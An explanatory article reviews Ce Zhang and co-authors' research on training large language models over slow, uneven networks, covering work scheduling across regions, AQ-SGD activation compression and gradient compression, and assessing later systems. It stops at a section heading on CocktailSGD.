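# Ce Zhang's research on training large AI models over slow and uneven networks

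## Why slow links hold back the training of large models

Ce Zhang is a computer scientist who studies how machine-learning systems move data. According to his University of Chicago profile, he earned his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and was an associate professor at ETH Zurich before moving to Chicago. In June 2022 he founded Together, a company that sells computing power for AI, with Vipul Ved Prakash, Chris Ré, Percy Liang and others. Together AI's *MLSys 2026* conference page lists him as founder and chief technology officer as of May 2026.

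In an early 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Cloud Intelligence at the speed of 5000 tok/s*, Zhang said his ten years of research with Ré were "always about data movement". Prakash, the chief executive, recalled that the founders first wondered whether they could build models with "GPUs around the internet". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training, and scattered ones can cost less than those in a large data center. Prakash said the problem was the traffic between the scattered GPUs, which the founders would have to compress.

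Zhang and his co-authors addressed the problem of slow links in three papers. In *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2022) worked out which machine should do which part of the job when some links are much faster than others. In *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Quantization with Guarantees*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) compressed the intermediate results machines pass along. *CocktailSGD* (2023) combined several ways of compressing the data machines exchange to keep their copies of a model in agreement. All three papers concern foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

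### One training step on many machines

A language model is a stack of layers, each with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training repeats three steps many times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text. Each layer computes an output, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer produces a prediction, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong it is. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Computing the gradient for a layer's parameters requires the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output, so this pass also sends numbers from layer to layer, in the opposite direction. Finally, the update shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

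In the standard method, each training step starts from the parameters updated in the previous step, so a late message delays every step after it. Training on a single GPU would largely avoid this problem, but the largest models don't fit on one. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, such as the Nvidia A40, holds about a seventh of that.

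Engineers therefore split the model across machines. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds one stage, a run of consecutive layers, and passes its results to the machine with the next stage. To keep all the stages busy, the system divides the batch into micro-batches, so the first machine can start on the next micro-batch while the second machine works on the previous one. The number of layers in the model limits how many stages there can be. Data parallelism adds more machines by giving them copies of the same layers. The copies process different text at the same time and average their gradients before the update, so they stay identical.

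Wang and colleagues illustrate the combination with four machines. Machines 1 and 2 hold the first and second half of one copy of the model, and machines 3 and 4 hold the same halves of another copy. Three kinds of data then cross the network:

- activations, forward from machine 1 to machine 2 and from machine 3 to machine 4;
- gradients on those activations, backward along the same two links;
- parameter gradients, between machines 1 and 3, which hold the same layers, and between machines 2 and 4.

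Activation traffic grows with the amount of text. Yuan (2023), in the lecture slides *Accommodating LLM Training over Decentralized Computational Resources*, estimates it at about 24 megabytes per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) at each point where GPT-3 is split between machines. The backward traffic on the same link is equally large if it uses as many bits per number. Parameter gradients take up the same space however much text the batch contains, because there is one number for each parameter. A bigger batch therefore gives the machines more computing to do per byte of parameter gradients, and putting more layers in each stage gives them more to do per byte of activations. Both changes help on a slow network, as far as memory allows.

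Data centers also divide models in two other ways that work poorly over slow links. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs. All the GPUs in the group must then exchange and combine their partial results at every layer, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. Fully sharded training (ZeRO stage 3 or FSDP) stores only a slice of the parameters on each GPU, so a GPU must collect the missing slices from the others before it can compute a layer. It discards them afterwards, collects them again for the backward pass, and then exchanges data with the other GPUs once more to combine the gradients.

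In these exchanges, every layer has to wait for the slowest link. Delay also slows training, even when the messages are small. A model with 24 layers and tensor parallelism needs 48 group exchanges for each micro-batch. Yuan and colleagues measured a delay of 238 milliseconds between London and Seoul, and 48 such delays add up to more than 11 seconds, not counting the time to send the data. Their tests of Megatron, Nvidia's training software, support this. They tried every combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism within a fixed range on five kinds of network. Tensor parallelism was part of the best setting only on the fastest network, a standard data-center cluster, while the other four did best with pipeline and data parallelism alone.

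### How long the data takes to arrive

A model with 1.3 billion parameters has 1.3 billion gradient numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they total 2.6 gigabytes, or 20.8 gigabits. Dividing that by the link's bandwidth gives the time needed to send the gradients once for averaging.

| Link | Bandwidth | Time to send 2.6 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's NVLink, inside one server | 150 gigabytes per second each way | 0.02 seconds |
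| Fast data-center network | 100 Gbps | 0.2 seconds |
| Ordinary cloud network | 10 Gbps | 2 seconds |
| Good link between nearby cities | 1 Gbps | 21 seconds |
| London to Seoul, as Yuan and colleagues measured it | 0.34 Gbps | 61 seconds |
| Link of a typical volunteer project | 100 Mbps | 3.5 minutes |

The last row is not pessimistic, since Wang and colleagues put the usual range for open collaborative projects at 10 to 400 megabits per second. Training needs such a transfer at every step. The computation for a step on one million tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations for a model of this size, by the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. Sixty-four Nvidia V100 GPUs, the number that Yuan and colleagues used, would finish that in about two seconds at half their peak speed. The transfer takes a tenth as long as the computation on the fast network but ten times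 as long at 1 Gbps, which leaves the GPUs idle for most of the run.

In practice, averaging roughly doubles the volume in this calculation, because each machine sends out its gradients and then passes on or receives the averaged result. Pipeline parallelism reduces the volume, because each machine averages only the gradients of the layers it holds. With eight equal stages, each machine has 325 megabytes to send, which takes 2.6 seconds at 1 Gbps, although activations now cross the network as well.

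Yuan's slides give estimates for whole training runs. Training a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 32 machines, each with four A100 GPUs, takes about 200 hours of computation. Each machine also sends and receives about 4 petabytes (4 million gigabytes) during the run, which takes 93 hours at 100 Gbps and 930 hours at 10 Gbps. For a model of GPT-3's size on 196 machines with eight GPUs each, Yuan estimates about 400 hours of computation, and 279 hours of communication at 100 Gbps or 2,790 hours at 10 Gbps.

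A machine can send one piece of data while it computes the next, and if the two overlap perfectly, the run lasts only as long as the longer of them. The smaller model would then take 200 hours at 100 Gbps, because computing takes longer than sending. At 10 Gbps, which is still a data-center speed, it would take 930 hours, because sending would then take longer than computing. At 1 Gbps, sending the same data would take 9,300 hours, which is more than a year. Overlap alone cannot make up for links that slow, so the machines have to send less data or send most of it over faster links.

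### Three meanings of "decentralized"

All three papers use the word "decentralized", which has at least three meanings in the literature. It can mean that the machines are far apart, that no central server collects and redistributes the results, or that anyone may join with their own hardware. A training run can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, a company that links two of its own data centers trains on machines that are far apart, but it keeps full control and doesn't let outsiders join.

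Zhang's earlier work used the second meaning. *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) analyzed a "gossip" method in which each machine averages its parameters only with its neighbors, such as the two beside it in a ring, so no single machine handles all the traffic. The paper proved that after enough steps the method converges at the same rate as training with a central server. In experiments with up to 112 GPUs, it ran up to ten times faster when bandwidth was low or delay was high. The models were small by present standards (the image classifiers had 20 or 32 layers), and every machine held a complete copy, so the method in that form can't train a model that exceeds one GPU's memory.

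In the papers of 2022 and 2023, "decentralized" means that the machines are far apart, or at least that the links between them are slow. In their scheduling paper, Yuan and colleagues assume that a planner knows the speed of every link and assigns the work in advance, and that all devices stay online without failure. Wang and colleagues rented between 8 and 32 cloud machines from Amazon and throttled the connections between them to imitate a slow network. *CocktailSGD* contrasts "decentralized infrastructure" with data centers that have fast interconnects, so the word describes the network there too. None of the three papers includes a test in which strangers could join or leave the run.

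Later authors disagree on terminology. In their survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), Dong, Jiang and colleagues distinguish "community-driven" from "organizational" decentralization by who supplies the machines. They class both 2022 papers as community-driven, though their comparison lists neither as focusing on fault tolerance, which a volunteer project would almost certainly need. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, uses "decentralised" only for training on community hardware with no central coordinator, and "distributed" for training across distant sites under one coordinator. By that definition, Zhang and his co-authors' experiments were distributed training. The distinction matters when the experiments are used as evidence about control of AI, because a method that works across distant machines under one coordinator may still fail among volunteers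 without one.

### The idle GPUs of 2022

The 2022 scheduling paper does give open participation as the reason for the work. Yuan and colleagues estimated that one training run of GPT-3 would cost about $4 million at Amazon's standard prices of the time, and that even a 1.3-billion-parameter model would occupy 64 V100 GPUs for a week, at $32,000. They noted that the industry had shipped 101 million GPUs for personal computers in the last quarter of 2021 alone, and that many of them were underused. They also had a precedent in Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move and was using more than 40,000 Nvidia and AMD GPUs at once. They estimated that the extra electricity and cooling for a volunteer running a V100 would cost 50 to 100 times less than Amazon's spot price, the discounted rate for spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. Together AI's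 *NeurIPS 2022* (2022), a post for the conference where both 2022 papers appeared, repeated the argument and described the company's aim as a "decentralized cloud".

These figures are dated, and some support the argument better than others. The shipment count covers graphics chips of every grade, many of them far weaker than the data-center cards in the experiments, and the paper gives no figure for how many stood idle. The cost ratio compares a volunteer's running costs with a rental price that also covers the hardware, the building and the provider's profit, so it holds only for people who already own a suitable GPU and charge nothing for its use. The ratio comes from a 2018 news article about the cost of mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Folding@home is also a weaker precedent than its size suggests, because each volunteer's computer runs a piece of simulation alone and returns the result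 later, whereas the GPUs in a training run must exchange data at every step.

Slow links also reduce the saving. A GPU that is waiting for data still draws some power and ties up its owner's machine. If the network made a run ten times as long and the GPUs drew full power throughout, an advantage of 50 to 100 times would shrink to 5 to 10 times.

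## Assigning the work to suit an uneven network

The links in a slow network usually differ in speed. When Yuan and colleagues measured the connections between Amazon's data centers, the one between London and Ireland was about three times as fast as the one between London and Seoul. Training traffic is also uneven, because some pairs of GPUs exchange large amounts of data at every step and others exchange none. The team's scheduler therefore tries to put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links.

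### How the scheduler counts the cost

The unit of work is a tasklet, the forward and backward computation of one pipeline stage on one micro-batch. With D_PP stages and D_DP copies of the model, a step has D_PP × D_DP tasklets, and each goes to a different GPU. For simplicity, this count assumes each copy processes one micro-batch per step, though a real run sends many through each pipeline.

The scheduler takes two matrices as input, which give the delay and bandwidth between every pair of GPUs. It also takes two amounts of data: c_DP, the bytes of parameter gradients in one stage, and c_PP, the bytes of activations that one stage sends to the next for each micro-batch. It then searches for the assignment with the lowest communication time. It leaves out computing time because the GPUs are assumed to be identical.

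The first decision is which GPUs hold the same stage, since these must average their gradients. Each GPU in such a group takes charge of an equal share of the stage's gradients, c_DP / D_DP bytes. It collects that share from the others, adds up the numbers and sends the result back. The time for a group is therefore

max over d of Σ 2 × (delay(d, d′) + c_DP / (D_DP × bandwidth(d, d′))),

where d is a GPU in the group and the sum runs over all the other GPUs d′ in it. The groups work at the same time, so the slowest GPU in the slowest group determines the total.

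Next, the scheduler pairs each GPU with one in the neighboring stage. Each pair takes 2 × (delay + c_PP / bandwidth) to exchange activations and their gradients. For any two groups, the scheduler can efficiently find the pairing that minimizes the slowest pair's exchange time.

Finding the best order for the stages is an open-loop travelling salesman problem, in which the route must visit every group once in the least total communication time, without returning to the start. Suppose eight cities hold one stage each and a micro-batch produces 8.4 megabytes of activations. With the delays and bandwidths that Yuan and colleagues measured, the fastest order is Seoul, Tokyo, Oregon, Ohio, Virginia, Ireland, London, Frankfurt. A micro-batch then needs about 1.6 seconds of communication to go through the pipeline and back, and crosses each ocean once in each direction. If London were next to Seoul,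 communication over that link alone would take 0.87 seconds.

### An illustration with four GPUs

For example, a model with 1.3 billion parameters might be split into two stages and trained on two GPUs in Ohio and two in Tokyo. At two bytes per number, each stage has 1.3 gigabytes of gradients. One micro-batch of 2,048 tokens, with 2,048 numbers per token (the model's width), produces 8.4 megabytes of activations. Links within each location carry 2 Gbps with a delay of 5 milliseconds, and the link between the two locations carries 0.694 Gbps with a delay of 130 milliseconds.

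| Layout | Averaging gradients | Passing activations and their gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each city holds one stage, so averaging stays inside the city | 2 × (0.005 + 2.60) = 5.21 s | 2 × (0.130 + 0.097) = 0.45 s | 5.7 s |
| Each city holds a whole pipeline, so averaging crosses the Pacific | 2 × (0.130 + 7.49) = 15.25 s | 2 × (0.005 + 0.034) = 0.08 s | 15.3 s |

The first layout is almost three times as fast, because it sends the small messages over the slow link. Adding micro-batches increases the pipeline's share of the time, while the GPUs still average their gradients only once per step. If every micro-batch added the full pipeline time, the second layout would become faster at 27 micro-batches.

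Overlapping communication with computation can hide much of the pipeline's communication time, provided the link carries data both ways at once. A V100 at half its peak speed needs about 0.13 seconds to process this micro-batch in one stage, and sending the activations one way takes about 0.10 seconds. The system that Yuan and colleagues built overlaps the two by using separate queues on each GPU for receiving, computing and sending. Their formula for communication time leaves out this overlap, so it can lead to the wrong layout when there are many micro-batches.

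### Searching for a good assignment

There are about 4.5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to divide 64 GPUs into eight groups of eight. Many are equivalent when some GPUs share a location, but far too many remain to try them all. Yuan and colleagues therefore use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate divisions. It picks two at random, combines them into a new one, and tries to improve it by swapping GPUs between groups. If the result is better than the worst candidate in the population, it replaces that candidate.

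The choice of swaps matters most. The standard Kernighan-Lin rule, from 1970, adds up the weights of all the links that a swap would move into or out of a group. This works when every link counts toward the total. The sum is a poor guide here because a few slow links account for most of the averaging time, and each GPU uses only one link to the next stage.

The new rule starts with the fastest link inside each of two groups. A fast link helps little there, because the group has to wait for its slow links. If one of the two GPUs it connects moves to the neighboring stage, the link can carry pipeline traffic instead. The rule therefore tries only four swaps, each exchanging one end of the first group's fastest link for one end of the second group's. It estimates the gain by comparing a GPU's average link to the other group with the fast link that would replace it. In the paper's comparison,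 both rules produced better assignments than random placement, and the new rule clearly beat Kernighan-Lin.

### What the experiments measured

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on 64 V100 GPUs in five network settings. They left the first two networks as Amazon supplied them. For the other three, they imposed delays and bandwidth limits, basing those for the long-distance links on their measurements between Amazon regions.

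| Setting | Links within a site or machine | Links between them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard data center, 8 machines | 150 gigabytes per second each way | 25 Gbps |
| Spare data-center capacity, 36 machines | 100 Gbps in the four-GPU machines | 10 Gbps |
| Two data centers, Ohio and Virginia | 10 Gbps | 1.12 Gbps, 10 ms |
| Four US regions | 2 Gbps, 5 ms | 1.0–1.3 Gbps, 10–70 ms |
| Eight regions worldwide | 2 Gbps, 5 ms | 0.3–1.3 Gbps, 10–250 ms |

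The model had the architecture of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, with 24, 32 or 40 layers. In the worldwide setting, the system ran up to 4.8 times as fast as Megatron and 3.6 times as fast as DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training software. In the other settings, it was 1.2 to 2.5 times as fast. Training with the scheduler was up to 2.7 times as fast as training with the same system when the tasklets were placed at random.

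Megatron has no comparable scheduler, so the researchers ran it with the same random layouts. That makes it a weak baseline on a worldwide network, where an engineer would probably group the GPUs by city. The paper includes no test of a sensible handmade layout, so it is unclear how much of the 2.7 requires a search.

The comparison with a data center matters more to the case for scattered GPUs. The paper gives the slowdown of the worldwide setting as 1.7 to 3.5 times in its introduction and results, but as 1.7 to 2.3 times at the start of its evaluation and in Together AI's conference post. Neither text explains the difference, so the wider range is safer to use. The slowdown shrank with larger batches and deeper models. At a slowdown of 3.5 times, scattered GPUs save money only if they cost less than 29 percent as much per hour as data center GPUs.

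Yuan and colleagues also rented 32 A40 GPUs in two US regions from the cloud provider FluidStack and used the network as it was. The 1.3-billion-parameter model, with 40 layers and the largest batch, reached 27.4 percent of the GPUs' peak speed, and models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters reached 26.4 and 29.7 percent. This test shows the method works on real long-distance links and larger models, but the network was much better than the worldwide one. The two regions exchanged data at almost 4 Gbps, with a delay of 22 milliseconds, and links within each region carried more than 10 Gbps.

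In each of these tests, the authors ran only part of the training and checked that the intermediate results agreed across settings. Throughput is still a fair measure because the scheduler changes only where each computation happens. The batch, the averaged gradients and the update stay the same, so the model needs the same number of steps wherever its tasklets run. A system that sustains twice the speed per step will finish the whole run in half the time.

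Keeping the plan working is harder than making it. The paper assumes identical GPUs that never fail or leave, and links that stay stable for a reasonable time. A data center comes close to meeting these conditions, but a network of volunteers does not. If each of 64 volunteers disconnected once a week on average, one would leave about every two and a half hours. Each departure would interrupt a pipeline, and the plan would no longer fit the remaining machines.

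### Pipelines that survive departures

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) distributes work without a central plan across machines that are unreliable and differ in speed. Several machines hold each stage of the model, and any of them can process an arriving micro-batch. Small routing programs send each micro-batch to the machine with the least accumulated processing time, so a GPU that is twice as fast receives twice as much work. Machines behind slow links also receive less. If a machine stops responding, the routing program sends the micro-batch to another machine in the same stage. At regular intervals, a machine from the least busy stage moves to the busiest one and downloads that stage's current parameters.

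To test the last feature, Ryabinin and colleagues simulated 32 hours of recorded arrivals and departures of cheap cloud machines that the provider can reclaim. Without rebalancing, throughput in the final hour fell to 45 percent of the best possible. Moving a machine every five minutes kept it at 89 percent.

They also trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 such machines, each with a T4, a modest data-center GPU. Its learning curve resembled that of a conventional run on 128 A100 GPUs. This is stronger evidence than the 2022 tests that training can work on unreliable hardware, but the model was unusual because its layers shared parameters. It had only about 1 billion parameters but needed as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model, so there were far fewer gradients to average. In a separate throughput test, the T4s reached 92 percent of the speed they would have had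 with a perfect network when the layers shared parameters, but only 46 percent when they did not.

Ryabinin and colleagues also gave a reason to expect slow links to matter less as models grow. Computation grows faster than communication, which they call the square-cube law. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, but sending the result takes only n² numbers. In a language model, doubling the width quadruples most of the computation but only doubles the size of the activations. They measured the effect on V100 GPUs with 500 Mbps links and one layer per GPU. The GPUs were busy 18 percent of the time with a small model, 32 percent with a model of width 4,096, and 82 percent with layers as wide as GPT-3's (12,288). With a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, these figures fell to 3, 15 and 60 percent.

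The law applies to layer width and to activations. Adding more layers of the same width does not help unless each GPU holds more of them, and parameter gradients grow as fast as the computation. Faster GPUs also reduce the benefit, since they finish sooner and then wait for the same messages. In the throughput test with shared layers, A100s reached only 66 percent of the speed they would have on a perfect network, compared with 92 percent for the slower T4s.

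Han Zhang, Liu and Xu (2026) give a less hopeful example in *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training*. They consider a 70-billion-parameter model in which each GPU computes for 50 milliseconds per micro-batch and then sends 30 megabytes. At 200 Mbps the transfer takes 1.2 seconds, so the GPUs are idle about 96 percent of the time. Even at 500 Mbps the transfer would take almost ten times as long as the computation. These figures are estimates, but *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for training over the internet, also concludes that home connections limit pipelines well before computing speed does. Slow links can therefore be inadequate even when the model is large.

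### Planning for different kinds of GPU

Later schedulers drop the assumption that all GPUs are alike. *HexiScale* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Binhang Yuan from the 2022 paper, lets each pipeline have its own number of stages and its own share of the batch. Faster GPUs can then hold more layers, and several GPUs in one machine can split a layer if the links between them are fast enough. The scheduler also tries giving the fastest links either to the pipelines or to gradient averaging, because either can be the bottleneck. Giving them to the pipelines helps more when pipelines are long and batches are large, while giving them to gradient averaging helps more when pipelines are short and batches are small.

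In tests with models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, *HexiScale* was 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast as other systems for mixed GPUs. On average it reached 83 percent of the throughput of a uniform cluster with about the same total computing power and ordinary Ethernet links. Mixing GPUs therefore reduced throughput fairly little on a decent network, where the machines in the mixed clusters exchanged data at 5.6 Gbps. The tests did not include home connections.

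Strati and colleagues (2025) compared their planner, *Sailor*, with the 2022 scheduler. For a 350-million-parameter model on A100 GPUs in two cloud regions, *Sailor*'s plans had 5.9 times the throughput in simulation. *Sailor* found them within a second, while the older scheduler needed hundreds of seconds on large clusters. Strati and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the older scheduler's formula for rating plans, which counts only communication, and to its lack of any memory check. With a 2.7-billion-parameter model, the older scheduler's plans did not fit in the GPUs' memory.

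The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 2022 method, which takes the number of stages and copies as given. Strati and colleagues had to generate every combination for it, and their own planner could also split layers within a machine. Both methods still favor the layout that did best in the Ohio and Tokyo illustration. *Sailor* always keeps gradient averaging within one region and lets only pipelines span regions.

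More kinds of GPU do not always help. *Sailor* left all the V100s unused when it was offered 128 A100s and 128 older V100s for the small model, because adding them would not have made training faster. Planning also becomes much slower as the number of GPU types grows, and a volunteer project could easily have dozens. With 256 GPUs of each type, the search took 0.3 seconds for one type, 6.2 seconds for two and 4,900 seconds for three.

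Moving whole layers between GPUs balances the load only coarsely. If a GPU holds five layers, moving one changes its load by 20 percent, and a fast GPU may lack the memory for another. *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a system unconnected with ETH Zurich, therefore balances the load mainly by giving pipelines different amounts of data. Yu and colleagues report training up to twice as fast as existing systems and a search up to 56 times as fast. They say that *HexiScale* balances work only within each pipeline, but in that paper Yan and colleagues describe dividing the batch according to each pipeline's speed, and report that throughput fell by almost 10 percent without this. The idea is less new than Yu and colleagues suggest, though their search is more thorough.

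On slower links, even a well-balanced plan leaves GPUs waiting for the network. In *GeoMesh*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) connected four different GPUs through emulated links of 580 to 940 Mbps and trained a 150-million-parameter model. They used local training, in which each GPU takes many steps alone before synchronizing with the others. When every GPU had equal work, the fastest spent 21 percent of its time waiting for slower GPUs and 66 percent waiting for the network. *GeoMesh* gives faster GPUs more local steps and compresses what the GPUs exchange about 32-fold. Because these changes alter the updates themselves, throughput alone is not enough to compare methods. Shin and colleagues therefore measured the time needed to reach a given quality of prediction, which *GeoMesh* cut by up to 70 percent compared with other methods.

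## Compressing what the GPUs send each other

A good layout puts the heaviest traffic on the fastest links but doesn't make the messages smaller. Zhang and his co-authors also compressed the messages, first the activations and then the parameter gradients. Wang and colleagues call their method for activations AQ-SGD. The Q stands for quantization, which means sending each number with fewer bits, and SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random samples of the data. The code is called AC-SGD, with a C for compression, in the repository of DS3Lab, the ETH Zurich group that developed it with a group at Stanford.

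### Why rounding activations biases the gradient

Quantizers often round up or down at random, so that the errors average to zero. For example, 0.5 becomes 0 half the time and 1 half the time. This works fairly well for parameter gradients, because the machines add them up and the errors largely cancel over many steps.

Activations go into further layers that are non-linear, so the output of those layers does not change in proportion to their input. Suppose the next layer computes max(0, a − 0.6), which stays at zero until the activation a exceeds 0.6. At a = 0.5, the gradient with respect to a is 0. Random rounding is equally likely to turn a into 0, where the gradient is 0, or 1, where the gradient is 1, so the gradient averages 0.5. More training does not remove this error, because the error pushes the parameters in the same wrong direction on average.

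The convergence proofs for two earlier methods, AC-GC and TinyScript, assume there is no such bias. Zhang was a co-author of TinyScript. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning with activations rounded directly to a few bits could leave a language model worse than no fine-tuning at all. The damage also grew with the number of pipeline stages, since each boundary adds more errors. In their tests with a smaller model, direct rounding worked tolerably with two stages and poorly with more.

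### Sending only the change

Fine-tuning usually goes through the same dataset several times. Between two passes the model changes only a little, so its activations for a given piece of text change only a little too. AQ-SGD uses this by keeping a stored message m for every training example, on both sides of each link:

1. The first time an example comes up, the sending machine transmits its activation a in full precision, and both machines store it as m.
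2. The next time, the sender computes the new activation and transmits only the quantized change, Q(a − m).
3. Both machines update their stored copy: m ← m + Q(a − m).
4. The receiving machine uses m as the input to its layers and sends back a quantized gradient.

Two bits can represent four values. If activations range from −12 to 12, each value covers an interval 6 wide, and the error can be as large as 3. If the changes range from −0.4 to 0.4, each interval is 0.2 wide and the error is at most 0.1. Any remaining error is part of the difference a − m at the next visit, so the machines can correct it then. As training settles, the changes shrink and the same 2 bits represent them more precisely.

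AQ-SGD rounds the backward gradients directly and therefore gives them more bits, between 4 and 8 in the main tests. An independent experiment supports this choice. In *Activations and Gradients Compression for Model-Parallel Training* (2024), Rudakov, Beznosikov and colleagues trained a small image classifier with directly rounded 4-bit activations. It labeled 93 percent of test images correctly when the backward gradients had 8 bits, but only 83 percent when they had 4.

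Wang and colleagues proved that AQ-SGD converges at the rate O(1/√T), the same rate as uncompressed SGD. After T steps, the average squared size of the gradient is at most a constant divided by √T, so four times as many steps halve the bound. The proof assumes that the layers and their gradients respond smoothly to small changes, that the gradients stay bounded, and that the gradient from a random example is correct on average with limited variance. The quantizer must also be correct on average, with a typical error below about 71 percent of the size of the vector it rounds. The proof's main advance over earlier ones is that it does not assume rounded activations give unbiased gradients.

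The guarantee is weaker in practice than the rate suggests. The constant grows with the number of training examples, because the model changes more between visits to the same example when the dataset is larger. Where that term dominates, doubling the dataset quadruples the steps needed for the same bound. The proof also doesn't cover the settings used in the experiments, so the evidence that 2 to 4 bits are enough is experimental. The proof requires finer rounding. By the team's rough estimate, a simple quantizer needs 6 bits for a vector of a thousand numbers and 11 bits for a million, and a single message in the GPT-2 tests contained 1.6 million. The theorem also covers only plain SGD, while the tests used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

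### How much faster AQ-SGD was

The main experiments fine-tuned two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. GPT-2 learned to predict text from Wikipedia and from abstracts of research papers. DeBERTa, a model for classifying text, learned to judge whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question. Wang and colleagues split each model across eight V100 GPUs, and used 32 to train four copies together. With 2 to 4 bits for activations, AQ-SGD needed almost as few steps as training without compression. Direct rounding at the same precision often produced a clearly worse model or failed to converge.

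The table gives the throughput for GPT-2 in sequences of 1,024 tokens per second.

| Bandwidth | No compression (32 bits) | AQ-SGD (3 bits forward, 6 backward) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbps | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 Gbps | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 500 Mbps | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 300 Mbps | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 Mbps | 0.5 | 3.4 |

AQ-SGD lost only 15 percent of its speed when the link was a hundred times slower. At 100 Mbps, one set of GPT-2 activations takes about half a second to send at 32 bits and 63 milliseconds at 4 bits. The 4-bit transfer is not much longer than the 45 milliseconds that a GPU takes for its part of the forward pass, and the two can overlap.

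AQ-SGD reached the same loss up to 4.3 times as fast as uncompressed training. When the team added an existing method that compresses parameter gradients to 4 bits, the speedup rose to 4.9 times. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit, because the baseline sent 32-bit numbers, and using 16-bit numbers would have halved its traffic. The tests also limited only bandwidth, and compression does not shorten the long delays between distant cities.

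### Storage and the first pass

Wang and colleagues estimated that the stored messages take up about 1 terabyte for GPT-2, on datasets of a few million tokens. They kept the messages on solid-state drives and loaded each one while the GPU worked on other examples, so storage barely slowed the training. They also found that storing the messages at 8 bits did no noticeable harm. But the space needed grows with the dataset. At Yuan's figure of 24 megabytes per thousand tokens, the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3 would need 7.2 petabytes on each side of every link.

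A more basic limit is that AQ-SGD saves no time on the first pass through the data, when every example is new. The main tests used ten passes. At 100 Mbps, one pass at 0.5 sequences per second followed by nine at 3.4 is 4.3 times faster than ten passes at 0.5, which matches the reported gain. By the same calculation, the gain falls to 1.7 times with two passes and disappears with one. In pretraining, when a model first learns language from a very large body of text, it typically processes most of that text only once.

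The team also trained from random starting parameters, and AQ-SGD's results again stayed close to those of uncompressed training. This shows that the method doesn't depend on a well-trained starting model. But the training made 20 passes over the same small datasets, so it doesn't show whether the method works when each example is seen only once. The team suggested storing typical activations for clusters of similar examples, but left this for future work.

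The later *TAH-QUANT* (2025) does without the stored messages. It quantizes activations in small blocks, each with its own scale, after applying a transformation that spreads unusually large values over many numbers. This makes direct rounding much more accurate. A model with 1.2 billion parameters, pretrained on 6 billion tokens with 3- and 4-bit activations, reached a perplexity of 20.64 on new text, against 20.67 without compression. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) The run took place inside one server, so it tested model quality but not training speed on a slow network. It is still much closer to real pretraining than anything in the AQ-SGD experiments, and it suggests that careful rounding can replace the stored messages, although going down to 2 bits often prevented convergence.

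Rudakov and colleagues raise a different concern, that a model can come to depend on the compression. Their image classifier, trained with activations rounded directly to 2 bits, was right 92 percent of the time with rounding and 77 percent without it. This matters because people will often run the finished model on a single machine, with nothing to compress. Methods that correct their errors over time seem to reduce the problem. When the team used AQ-SGD and sent only the largest tenth of the values, accuracy was about the same with and without compression. But it was only 84 to 86 percent, well below the 92 percent they got by sending the largest tenth without any stored messages. The AQ-SGD proof doesn't cover that combination, because it assumes the compression is correct on average, and always dropping the small values is not.

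### Three ways to shrink gradients

Activation compression does not reduce the other large flow of data, the parameter gradients. Researchers had worked on compressing these for years before 2022, and had a simple remedy for the errors called error feedback. Each machine keeps whatever it didn't send and adds it to the next step's gradient. If a parameter's gradient is 0.1 at every step and the machine sends only values above 0.5, the accumulated value is sent at the sixth step, so the information is delayed rather than lost. Alistarh, Hoefler and colleagues wrote in *The Convergence of Sparsified Gradient Methods* (2018) that sending only the largest gradients and accumulating the rest can cut the traffic per step by a factor of up to a thousand while preserving accuracy.

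This remedy doesn't transfer easily to activations. A parameter's leftover gradient still makes sense at later steps because the parameter is the same one. But an activation belongs to one piece of text, so adding its leftover error to another piece's activation would only add noise. Rudakov and colleagues suggest this is probably why ordinary error feedback did not improve accuracy in their tests. AQ-SGD avoids the problem by keeping a separate memory for each example.

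For gradients, Yuan's slides compare three kinds of compression and the weakness of each:

- **Random sparsification** sends a random selection of the numbers. Machines that share a random seed all pick the same ones, so they don't need to send the positions, but the selection may miss the largest values.
- **Top-K sparsification** sends the largest values. The machine has to find them, which takes computing time, and must also send their positions.
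- **Quantization** sends every number with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 1 gives at most 16-fold compression.

The positions can take more bits than the values. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each position takes 31 bits, while each value takes 16. Sending the top 1 percent therefore compresses the gradients about 34 times, instead of the 100 times possible if only the values were sent. The alternative is a mask that uses one bit per parameter to mark whether its value is sent, but a mask over the whole model limits the compression to less than 16 times.

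### How CocktailSGD combines them

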